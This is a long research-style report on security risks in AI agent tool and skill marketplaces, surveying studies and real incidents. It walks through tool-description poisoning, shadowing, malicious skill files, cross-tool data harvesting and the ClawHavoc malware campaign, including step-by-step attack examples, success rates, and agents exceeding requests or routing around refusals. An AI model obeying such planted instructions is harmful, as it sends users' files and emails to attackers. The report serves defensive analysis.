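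The people who switched off prompts had a reason to, since they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. At an assumed ten seconds each, 200 prompts would take more than half an hour. Reading them might not help much, because a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

This is approval fatigue, and it makes a long record of approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusals also have limited effect, since agents then look for another way to do the task. Some participants also found that an agent did more than they had asked while staying inside the workspace they had allowed.

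Designers can reduce the number of approval prompts, but the user then has to trust something else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposals and five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between approving repeatedly and accepting an automated review they could not inspect. Anthropic reports that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which cites that figure, points out that the method works only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

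The wording of the choice matters too. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limits "Always Allow" to a stated boundary, such as one kind of action on one set of files. Participants chose that option 3.5 times as often as they chose unlimited permission for a tool in the ordinary design. They were willing to stop answering prompts in both designs, but the limited option granted less access.

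Popularity mostly measures exposure, so it is a poor substitute for reading the code. Hsu and colleagues counted 280 million users of Chrome extensions that Google later removed for containing malware. Popularity can also result from where the marketplace places an item. When two skills for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, answered to the same spoken name, the odds of Alexa choosing the one with more ratings were 16 times higher, according to *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021). But the chosen skill also appeared in the user's phone app, where it was easy to rate. When the researchers had 12 volunteers rate a skill that Alexa had not been choosing, Alexa still didn't choose it. The ratings may therefore have resulted from Alexa's choices rather than caused them.

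### How earlier marketplaces turned out

The products in each of the earlier marketplaces resemble some kind of agent tool. Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 skills from seven national Alexa stores. These skills were voice applications, not folders of instructions. Moreno and colleagues followed the Chrome Web Store. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a 37-day trial in which researchers screened packages on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined the plugins that OpenAI then offered for ChatGPT.

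| Marketplace | Sample | Where the code ran | Closest agent tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 90,194 skills, January 2020 | Amazon's cloud or another server | Remote MCP server |
| Chrome Web Store | 366,617 extensions, 2020–2024 | The user's browser | Plugin, but with declared permissions |
| PyPI | 91,949 packages over 37 days | The user's machine | Local MCP server |
| ChatGPT plugins | 268 plugins, June 2023 | The author's server | Remote MCP server |

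Amazon reviewed Alexa skills before listing them, but Lentzsch and colleagues got around the review in several ways, including by publishing skills under the developer names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. A reviewer stopped them only when they tried Philips, which suggests that the outcome depended on who reviewed the skill. Such impersonation undermines Akerlof's remedy of brand names, because a customer cannot punish Samsung for a skill that Samsung didn't write.

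The researchers also published a harmless trip-planning skill, then changed the code on its server so that it asked users for their phone numbers. Amazon had checked the skill's listing and answers before the change, and changing the server's code did not trigger another review. The developer of a remote MCP server can likewise change its code without triggering another review.

Even so, they found no substantial malicious use of one attack that had worried earlier researchers, in which a skill imitates the spoken name of another. Some developers were imitating their own skills to make Alexa more likely to find them. Attackers do not always exploit an opening, and how many do probably depends on what they can steal. An Alexa skill could ask for a phone number, while an agent's tool may be able to read the user's email.

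Google struggled to keep out extensions it had already removed. Moreno and colleagues identified 17,021 extensions still in the store that closely resembled ones Google had removed for breaking its rules, and concluded that 86% of them were republished copies. Removal took months or even years. About 11% of the rule-breaking extensions still in the store when the study ended came from publishers with earlier violations, although Google's policy calls for suspending repeat offenders. Many of these extensions posed little danger. In the largest groups of similar extensions, 83% replaced the page that opens with a new browser tab, and some of the others were spam or had no content.

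That store gained about 106 new extensions a day. The major skill platforms have at times received more than 500 skills a day, and few of their operators have Google's resources.

PyPI lets anyone upload a package, and malicious ones can survive for a long time. *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Removal doesn't always end the danger, because mirror sites keep copies of the registry. *IntelliRadar* (2024) explains that mirrors copy new packages quickly but receive no formal notice when PyPI deletes one. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) later searched the major mirrors and identified over 4,500 malicious packages. Marketplaces that reuse listings from the MCP Registry could easily repeat this mistake by keeping listings the registry has deleted.

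But PyPI also provides the best evidence that checking a large open registry can be affordable. In the 37-day trial, an automated detector examined 91,949 packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day. *MalGuard* (2025) reports a similar workload from a different detector, which flagged 144 of the 64,348 packages uploaded over about five weeks. Reviewers confirmed 113 of those as malicious. Neither result shows how many malicious packages the detectors missed. Still, a registry could easily employ someone to review five packages a day, whereas reviewing all 2,500 a day would take a large staff.

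### A familiar problem, or a new one?

One could read this history as reassuring. Strangers have long supplied code for phones, browsers and programming languages, and people use all three every day. Phones became tolerably safe because the operating system confines each app, the user grants access to things like the camera, and the store reviews apps and can remove them. Iqbal and colleagues say many of the problems they found resemble those on earlier platforms, and they recommend some of the same remedies. A platform could host plugin code itself so that developers couldn't change it unnoticed, enforce permissions, and run each plugin in isolation.

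On this reading, agent marketplaces lack security because they are still young. The incentives Anderson described also delayed security on earlier platforms, whose owners added it once the damage became embarrassing.

The less reassuring reading is that those remedies relied on a boundary that agent tools don't have. An agent's model acts on a tool's description. In a phone's app store, a person rather than the phone reads an app's description, and the app's code runs inside limits that the description cannot change.

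Iqbal and colleagues found two companies' plugins that changed ChatGPT's behavior without the companies needing to break into anything. In a mild example, AMZPRO, a plugin for writing product descriptions on Amazon, told ChatGPT to reply in English. ChatGPT then answered only in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. Expedia's plugin told ChatGPT that it "ALWAYS uses Expedia plugin" for travel questions, and in the researchers' test ChatGPT did so even though two other travel plugins were available.

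The researchers counted six plugins that could take over a session and 35 that could collect excessive user data, though the plugins' developers may have meant no harm. When the researchers told OpenAI, the company replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. At least one plugin's developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it, which is the kind of situation Anderson described.

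Natural language had already weakened Alexa's permission system. A skill was supposed to request a user's phone number through a permission, but it could also ask the user aloud. Lentzsch and colleagues got a skill that did this past Amazon's review, and they identified 166 published skills that asked in conversation for data the permissions were meant to protect.

Agent skills take this further, because many consist only of language. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, examined 67,453 skills from ClawHub and found that only about 10% included code files. A scanner built for malicious packages has little to analyze in the rest. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious Python packages attacked during installation, so a reviewer knew where to start reading, but a harmful sentence can be anywhere in a skill. It may also look harmful only when compared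 with what the skill claims to do. Koc and colleagues therefore treat research on package malware as necessary but insufficient.

Each reading is right about a different harm. A sandbox can keep the invoice tool's handler out of the payroll, whatever the tool's description says. But it cannot stop the model from following instructions in that description to send each invoice to an outside address through the bookkeeper's own email tool. Each tool passes a check designed for a single app, even though the two together leak the invoices.

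To prevent such a leak, a host would have to control what passes between tools. Iqbal and colleagues suggest separate sandboxes with a defined way to share information, much as browsers keep websites apart. That seems the right direction, but isolation hinders agent tools more than phone apps, because most phone apps can do their jobs without one another, whereas people install agent tools largely so that an agent can combine them. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) also warn, in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, that agents undermine two assumptions behind much current security: that boundaries stay fixed and that a human is always present for critical decisions.

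The remedies used on phones would therefore stop a large class of attacks that tool marketplaces currently allow, although they would not make a poisoned description harmless. Attacks through language are new, but that is a poor reason to leave these remedies out.

### Who bears the responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, calls agent security a shared responsibility. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) divides that responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool providers, third parties such as merchants, and users. Model developers should defend against prompt injection. Deployers can use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and logs. Users decide how much access to grant, and greater access increases the possible damage.

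The list is a fair description of who can do what, but it defines tool providers in a single sentence, gives them no duties, and leaves out registries and marketplaces. A later passage mentions that some developers offer directories of vetted tools. The Forum also asks whether confirmations that people click through create an "illusion of oversight". None of this changes who pays after an attack, which was what mattered for the cash machines.

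A law can change it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements", including software, to design them securely and to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

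Whether the Act applies to a tool's author depends largely on whether the author supplies the tool as part of a commercial activity. The Act can cover free tools. If the accounting company gives away an MCP server to support its paid service, the company probably counts as a manufacturer. A programmer who shares free, open-source code without making money from it does not. The Act also creates an intermediate category, "open-source software stewards", for organisations that provide sustained support for free software intended for commercial use. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers and face no administrative fines.

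The Act treats marketplaces similarly. Under its recitals, which guide its interpretation, merely hosting software in an open repository or package manager does not count as supplying it to the market. An operator that supplies tools commercially can count as a distributor, which must take due care and must not supply a product it has reason to believe breaks the rules. A free community registry would mostly fall outside these duties.

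The Act's definitions fit some agent tools poorly. The Act defines software as consisting of computer code, so it is unclear whether a skill containing only English instructions qualifies. A remote MCP server that its author offers only as an online service may also fall outside the Act, which covers remote processing mainly where a product needs it to function. The host's maker must take care when building third-party components into its product, but a tool the bookkeeper adds later is probably not such a component.

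The Act could therefore change the financial costs and benefits of a review for companies that publish tools as part of their business. The programmer who gives away her invoice tool as a hobby would still pay $600 for a review that saves her $80.

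## Experiments on tool descriptions

Someone can publish a tool similar to the invoice tool but add a few sentences to its description that get the bookkeeper's agent to misuse tools that other people wrote. Since April 2025, researchers have measured how often this works. The attack's success rates range from zero to over 95%, partly because models differ and partly because the researchers measured different outcomes.

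### How a poisoned description works

Suppose the bookkeeper's host has two tools from separate servers: an email tool from his mail provider and an invoice tool from an attacker. The invoice tool's handler is harmless and finds invoices as promised. The attack goes like this:

1. The host requests the attacker's list of tools and puts the description in the model's context. After the usual sentence about looking up invoices comes some extra text. It names a common situation, such as emailing a customer, tells the agent what to do in that situation and gives a dull administrative reason.
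2. The bookkeeper asks the agent to email a customer about an overdue bill. He supplies the details himself, so the agent has no need for the invoice tool.
3. The model plans the task with every description in its context. It takes the extra text for guidance on how email works on this system and puts the attacker's address in the recipient field.
4. The host sees a call to a trusted tool, for a task the bookkeeper requested, and lets it through.
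5. The email tool sends the message to the attacker.

The attacker's tool never runs, so sandboxing it wouldn't stop the attack. A reviewer who tested the handler would find that it works. The model's mistake is understandable, because legitimate tools' descriptions often include advice about other tools, and the MCP specification's warning about untrusted annotations doesn't clearly cover descriptions.

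The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in its *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. Its researchers attacked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using a tool that supposedly added two numbers. In one experiment, the tool's description contained instructions to read private files, including login keys, and pass their contents to the tool in an extra parameter. The agent followed the instructions. Cursor showed a confirmation box before the call, but the box didn't display the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

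In the other experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email tool. The description of the number-adding tool now contained a false rule about email, and the agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. The two experiments show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it works.

In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described a version in which the agent does call the poisoned tool. A finance team's agent has access to a list of approved vendors, an email connector and an outside service that checks bank details. After the team has approved the service, its developer changes the service's description. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent summarizes the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes the summary in its call to the service. The service returns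 a plausible answer and keeps the summary.

This version leaves more evidence than shadowing, because the logs contain a call that sends the attacker's server far more data than it needs. Still, the analyst sees only an answer that looks normal, and each step is within the agent's permissions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the case was made up to illustrate the pattern. Microsoft does say that attackers' use of these techniques has been "observed in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents", but it names no affected organization and gives no count.

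### How often models obey

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first large test of tool poisoning, *MCPTox*, in August 2025. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, used language models to help write 1,312 test cases, then reviewed the cases by hand. (Their breakdown by attack type adds up to 1,497, so the exact number is unclear.) Each case pairs an innocent request with a poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned tool's description in the prompt beside the server's real tools, gave the model the request and recorded which tool it tried to call.

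The experiments covered 20 model settings, with some models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The attack succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The rate was 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 70.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 61.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off.

Models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the extra text. In 18.9% of the failures, it called the poisoned tool itself. These cases counted as failures because the attack was meant to work through a legitimate tool, but they could still harm the user.

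The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed one argument of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that made the agent call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool, and 26.7% when its description set a general rule for other tasks. The researchers suggest that a changed argument is harder for the model to notice because it is still calling the right tool.

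Wang and colleagues also tested commands from an older benchmark, InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the results that tools return. When they moved these commands into tool descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8b with reasoning was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for their own attacks. The older commands specified an action but not when or why to take it, and a poisoned description seems to need all three. A bare command in a tool result may seem like the next step because it arrives in the middle of a task, whereas a description is present from the start, among many others.

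Wrapping the order in emphatic markers raised the average success rate by only two percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the markers reduced success at changing arguments from 47.7% to 6.4%, though an attacker can easily avoid this drop by leaving them out.

The researchers conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is strong for reasoning, which raised the attack success rate by between 22 and 35 percentage points at all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. The evidence for size is weak, because the rates with reasoning on did not rise steadily from the smallest model to the largest. They were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%.

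### Attacks that have to finish the job

A model can request a harmful call that then fails, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, ran real tools and then inspected the agent's workspace, for example to see whether the agent had altered sensitive data. They modified 304 working tools to make 405 attack tools, then combined these with 65 ordinary tasks and six attacker goals to produce 2,000 attack instances.

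The benchmark covers 12 types of attack, of which five use a single trick and seven combine several. Only one consists purely of an instruction in a tool's description. Others use a false error message, a tool result made to look like it came from the user, or a parameter for information the tool doesn't need. The average success rate was 40.35% across all 12 types and ten models, and 20.21% for poisoned descriptions alone.

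That 20.21% is an average of very different models:

| Model | Poisoned description | Result posing as the user | Result posing as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 65.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% |

The other five models, all from the Llama and Qwen families, obeyed poisoned descriptions less than 5% of the time.

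GPT-5 almost never obeyed tool results disguised as user messages or error messages, but it obeyed nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. It also obeyed 30% of the instructions planted in outside data that a non-malicious tool retrieved. Perhaps its training had covered the first two kinds of attack better than the others. A model's resistance to one kind of injected text is poor evidence that it will resist other kinds.

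GPT-4o-mini's 2.6% is also hard to reconcile with its 61.8% in MCPTox. The wording of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues added a command to the description without stating when or why the model should follow it, and commands like that had almost no effect when Wang and colleagues tried them on Qwen3-8b. The low rates for the weaker models may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the models.

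An agent can also seem safe because it is bad at using tools. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall attack rate, 19.74%, but it completed only 34.10% of the users' tasks. To account for this, the researchers multiply the share of tasks an agent completes by the share of attacks that fail:

*net resilient performance = tasks completed × (1 − attack success rate)*

Llama 3.1 8B completed 34.1% of its tasks and 80.3% of attacks on it failed, so it scores 0.341 × 0.803, or about 27%. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded more often, at 37.17%, but it completed 84.33% of its tasks and had the best score, 53%. The formula makes it harder for an agent that completes few tasks to look secure, but it treats a lost task and a leaked file as comparable, which a user may not.

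The attack rate also doesn't measure how much harm each success does. The most successful single trick, at 76.5%, was adding an unnecessary parameter. In the benchmark's example, the parameter is the name of the language model. A user would much rather reveal that than lose a file, but both count as one success.

### Skills that hide a command

A skill gives an attacker more opportunity than a tool description, because an agent loads a skill to follow its instructions. In August 2026, Yang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, using 471 Linux commands from a public collection that security teams use to imitate real intrusions. Each of six language models wrote an innocent-sounding sentence for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a setup step that the agent had to complete before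 starting work.

The researchers then asked two coding agents, Gemini CLI (running Google's Gemini 3 Flash) and Qwen Code (running Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Plus), to build a simple web app. They told the agents to look through the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping for input. They also turned on automatic approval for every action and limited each run to two minutes.

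By their measure, the attack succeeded in 95.5–96.1% of completed runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6–74.0% with Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range is from a majority vote of three language models that judged the transcripts, and the higher figure includes a correction for a known error in the vote. Which model had written the innocent-sounding sentence made little difference. The agents explicitly recognized an attack in only 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs.

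In these rates, a run counts as a success if the agent said it would execute the setup command, even if it never did. The researchers looked separately for evidence that a command had been executed and confirmed it in just one run.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the two-minute limit and a restrictive sandbox, which they say stopped agents that had already decided to comply. They may be right, but they also report that in preliminary runs two minutes was enough for agents to either start the command or decline it. The study is good evidence that agents readily accept a harmful step in a skill, but very weak evidence about how often the step would run.

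The Qwen result also depends heavily on which model judges it. One of the three judging models counted 94.8% of the Qwen runs as successes and another only 22.4%, because Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step and then moved on without clearly committing to it. One author read a sample of the disputed transcripts without seeing the judges' votes. Extrapolating from that reading gives a success rate of 70.9% across all the runs, so the majority vote looks about right.

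An agent that runs every mandatory setup step would have an attack success rate close to 100%, so a high rate need not mean that the agent is especially easy to fool. Qwen Code often avoided the command without recognizing any danger. In 74 runs it skipped the step because the step seemed irrelevant to a web app, which Gemini CLI never did. The two agents differed most on commands that send data out of the machine, where the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time with Gemini CLI and 38.5% with Qwen Code. Sticking to the user's task can evidently provide some protection even when a model can't tell that a command is malicious.

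### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These studies measure different points in an attack, so their results don't show that poisoned skills are two or three times as dangerous as poisoned descriptions.

| Study | What the researchers altered | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tool descriptions | The model calls a legitimate tool to do the harmful act | 36.5% on average, 72.8% at most |
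| Zhang and colleagues | Tool names, descriptions, parameters and results, and outside data | The attacker achieves the goal in the workspace | 40.35% on average, 20.21% for descriptions alone |
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions in skills | The agent says it will run the harmful command, or runs it | 95.5–96.1% and 71.6–74.0% |

Suppose an agent says it will forward the bookkeeper's invoices, then calls the email tool and gets an error because the mail server is down. Under the definition for skills, the attack succeeded when the agent said it would forward the invoices, while under MCPTox's definition it succeeded when the agent called the tool. A check of the workspace would count the attack as a failure because no invoices were sent.

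The studies also calculate their rates from different totals. Wang and colleagues exclude invalid outputs, which some models produced in large numbers, while Zhang and colleagues divide by all attack instances. The models, tasks and attack texts differ too. Comparisons within a study are much safer, such as those between reasoning and no reasoning, or between GPT-5's responses to poisoned descriptions and to false error messages.

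### Winning the model's choice

Like an ordinary seller, an attacker who needs the agent to call his tool has to get it chosen over competing tools. In 2023, Expedia got ChatGPT to use its plugin for travel questions by putting an instruction to do so in the plugin's description. Later experiments measured how much such wording affects which tool an agent chooses.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They ran each test in both orders because models often favour the tool listed first. When they added one sentence to describe the tool as the most effective for its purpose and ask the model to use it whenever possible, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. Combining several edits raised the advantage to more than eleven to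 one.

Some edits worked only on some models. Saying that a famous company had developed or trusted the tool increased GPT-4.1's use of it by up to 44%, but barely increased Qwen2.5-7B's. Saying that the tool was actively maintained worked on both. GPT-4.1 still completed about as many tasks correctly as before, so a user would have no obvious sign that the agent had chosen a tool because of its description's wording.

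Those edits mixed praise with instructions. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested only praise that makes no checkable claim, such as calling a weather tool world-class. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested two small OpenAI models. Combining four kinds of praise raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini.

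A checkable technical specification did no better than a single superlative. This makes the lemons problem worse than in Akerlof's market, where buyers couldn't see quality. Here, an honest developer states something the buyer could verify, and the model gives it no more weight than an empty boast. The developer of a safer invoice tool gains little by describing its safeguards accurately if a rival can write "world-class".

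Praise could also lead a model to pick a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, GPT-5.4-nano picked it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share rose from 0% to 21%. But neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. Praise also had almost no effect when the rival tool asked for less personal data, although in those tests the user had explicitly said that the task didn't need any personal data.

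The order of a list can also determine which tool a model chooses. With identical listings, both models picked the first tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. A marketplace that lets tool authors influence their position in search results therefore gives them a valuable advantage. Wang recommends randomizing the order, hiding sales text from agents and stating each tool's limits in separate fields. When listings used fields without sales text, GPT-5.4-nano chose a capable tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%.

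These experiments don't prove that a malicious tool would be chosen in a real marketplace, where users usually decide what to install before the model chooses among the installed tools. The results matter more for agents that search a registry themselves. Promotional descriptions also make other attacks easier, so Zhang and colleagues paired them with harmful parameters or results. When the agent had an honest alternative, the attack using a promoted tool with an unnecessary parameter still succeeded 42.5% of the time.

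### Tools that take or corrupt each other's data

An attacker can present a tool as an add-on to a popular tool rather than a competitor. Suppose the bookkeeper's legitimate invoice tool accepts invoice numbers only in an unusual format. The attacker publishes a second tool whose description says that it converts numbers into that format and that the invoice tool requires it. The agent therefore calls the converter first and passes the converted number to the invoice tool.

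The converter can do its advertised job and still cause harm in two ways. It can request more than the invoice number, such as the customer's name and address, and send that data to its author. Or it can return the number of a different invoice, so the legitimate tool looks up the wrong one. *Les Dissonances*, by Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026, calls these cross-tool harvesting and polluting.

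In one example, the researchers built a helper for a YouTube search tool that requires its input as a comma-separated list. The helper offered to prepare the list. If a search concerned a particular election candidate, the helper's server could replace it with a search for a scandal about that candidate. The YouTube tool would then return real videos for a search the user had not requested. Because the replacement happened on a remote server, somebody reading the helper's published code would not find it.

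To see how common the problem was, the researchers built Chord, a program that writes malicious companions for a given tool and tests them on an agent. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. For at least 75% of the tools, Chord got a companion into the agent's work. Of those tools, 72% were open to harvesting and 68% to polluting, each roughly half of all 66.

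These percentages count tools for which Chord found a working attack, so they don't mean that 75% of attempts succeed. Calling the tools vulnerable is also a little unfair to the people who wrote them. A simpler input format would have made the YouTube helper seem less necessary, but the agent decided to trust it. LangChain's documentation makes such combinations more likely by recommending that developers import whole sets of tools rather than individual ones.

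Unlike in shadowing, the attacker's tool has to run here, so a host that tracked which data each tool needed could detect that the converter was receiving a customer's address. Polluted data is harder to catch because a wrong invoice number looks just like a right one.

### Do newer models resist better?

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones resist prompt injection much better, at least those from Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed figures. Many of these figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses.

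| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat and the other two rows from TechFeed. Only the last two rows are directly comparable. The benchmark used for them has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become so resistant that their scores hardly differed.

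A low success rate on the first attempt can make a model look much safer than it is, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of working, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, so the model probably resisted some attacks consistently.

Attackers who adapt their text to a model's responses are harder to resist. In a coding environment, such an attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Digital Applied (2026) gives a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with the same 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Newer models therefore resist adaptive attackers better, but the attacks still sometimes succeed.

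Opus 4.8 was much more vulnerable to prompt injection in browsers than in coding, but no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a large improvement, though it doesn't prove that no successful attack exists. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Results also depend on the test. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but 7.03% of attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in another. The second test may have used stronger attacks. A subtle attack can also work where an obvious one fails. The security company Reco planted an instruction in a customer record, worded as a helpful next step. Fable 5 followed it and looked up an unrelated sales deal, although it had refused to leak passwords or adopt a false identity. This was a single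 case in a vendor's own test, but a poisoned tool description disguises its instructions in a similar way.

Other companies' models may be less resistant to prompt injection than Anthropic's. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed attack success rates of 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three now have successors, but a marketplace serves whatever models its users run, including old and cheap ones.

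The main uncertainty is whether any of this improvement extends to tool descriptions. The published rates are for settings such as coding and browsing, and none is specific to descriptions. Developers have an obvious reason to train models to ignore orders in web pages and emails, since an agent seldom needs to obey those, but an agent does need to use tool descriptions. GPT-5 was nearly immune to two attacks delivered through tool results but obeyed almost half of those in descriptions, so a low rate for web pages should not reassure the bookkeeper much about his tools. Repeating the MCPTox tests on the latest models would settle the question and take fairly little work.

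### From a success rate to actual harm

All these experiments begin after the attacker has got a malicious tool or skill in front of the agent. In use, that is only one of several things that must happen. A rough estimate of the number of victims would be:

*victims = users who install the tool × share who trigger the attack × attack success rate × share of attacks that nothing else stops*

Suppose 10,000 people install a poisoned invoice tool, 30% of them trigger the attack once, and other protections stop half of the attacks that deceive the model. All three figures are invented. At MCPTox's average attack success rate of 36.5%, there would be about 550 victims. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% for a single attempt, there would be three. A better model could prevent nearly all the harm if its resistance extended to tool descriptions. But a bookkeeper who sends twenty emails a day gives the attacker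 many attempts.

Laboratory experiments measure only the third factor. They can't show how many people install malicious tools, and most of them leave out the protections that the fourth factor covers. Yang and colleagues turned on automatic approval, but in practice some users would see an approval prompt, and a few would read it. A company might also restrict where its email tool can send messages, which would work even if the model were deceived.

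Real attackers could also do better than the researchers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimize their attacks against particular defences, and they tested only single requests. An attacker hoping to steal money could try hundreds of wordings on the target agent before publishing the best one. The rates in real use could therefore be higher or lower than those measured.

An attacker who writes a local MCP server may not need to deceive the model, because the server's handler can copy the bookkeeper's files itself, even if the model resists every poisoned description. Poisoned text is more useful to an attacker whose own code can't reach the data, such as the author of a remote server or of a skill without scripts.

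## Audits of live marketplaces

Since early 2026, several teams have audited live marketplaces to count the malicious tools in them, which laboratory experiments can't do. The share of skills they found to be malicious ranges from 0.1% to almost 12%, and one criminal campaign accounts for much of the difference.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub in late January 2026. According to a timeline from the security site Secure Blink, at least 14 appeared between 27 and 29 January, and by 1 February there were over 230 across ClawHub and GitHub. The security company Koi (2026) then audited all 2,857 skills on the registry with the help of an OpenClaw agent. It judged 341 of them malicious, and one of its researchers validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills, which used nearly identical tactics, to a single campaign it named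 ClawHavoc.

A typical ClawHavoc skill offered something useful, such as summarizing YouTube videos, and had professional-looking documentation. Its prerequisites section listed another program as required. For Windows users, this was a trojan that recorded keystrokes, packed in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't look inside. Mac users got a link to a page with a command to paste into their terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals sell on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, login keys and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

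Fake prerequisites are hard to spot because real software has prerequisites too. The bookkeeper would not be suspicious of an invoice skill that needed a connector for his accounting package. An agent with command-line access could also install the prerequisite for him, as most of the coding agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment said they would. The malware was hosted on other websites, so a reviewer who searched the skill's folder would not find it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that the attackers could replace the malware without editing the skill.

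The skills' names show whom the attackers were targeting. Koi's counts by category add up to 345, not 335, so some must be slightly off.

| Lure | Skills |
|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallets and trackers | 111 |
| YouTube tools | 57 |
| Financial data and social media trends | 51 |
| Trading bots for Polymarket, a prediction market | 34 |
| Misspellings and variants of ClawHub's own name | 29 |
| Automatic updaters | 28 |
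| Google Workspace (email, calendars, documents) | 17 |
| Trackers of Ethereum transaction fees | 15 |
| Searches for lost bitcoin | 3 |

More than a third of the lures involved cryptocurrency, whose users Koi considers the most valuable targets. But the YouTube tools and updaters could have attracted almost anyone, and the Google Workspace skills were aimed at people who, like the bookkeeper, want an agent to handle their email.

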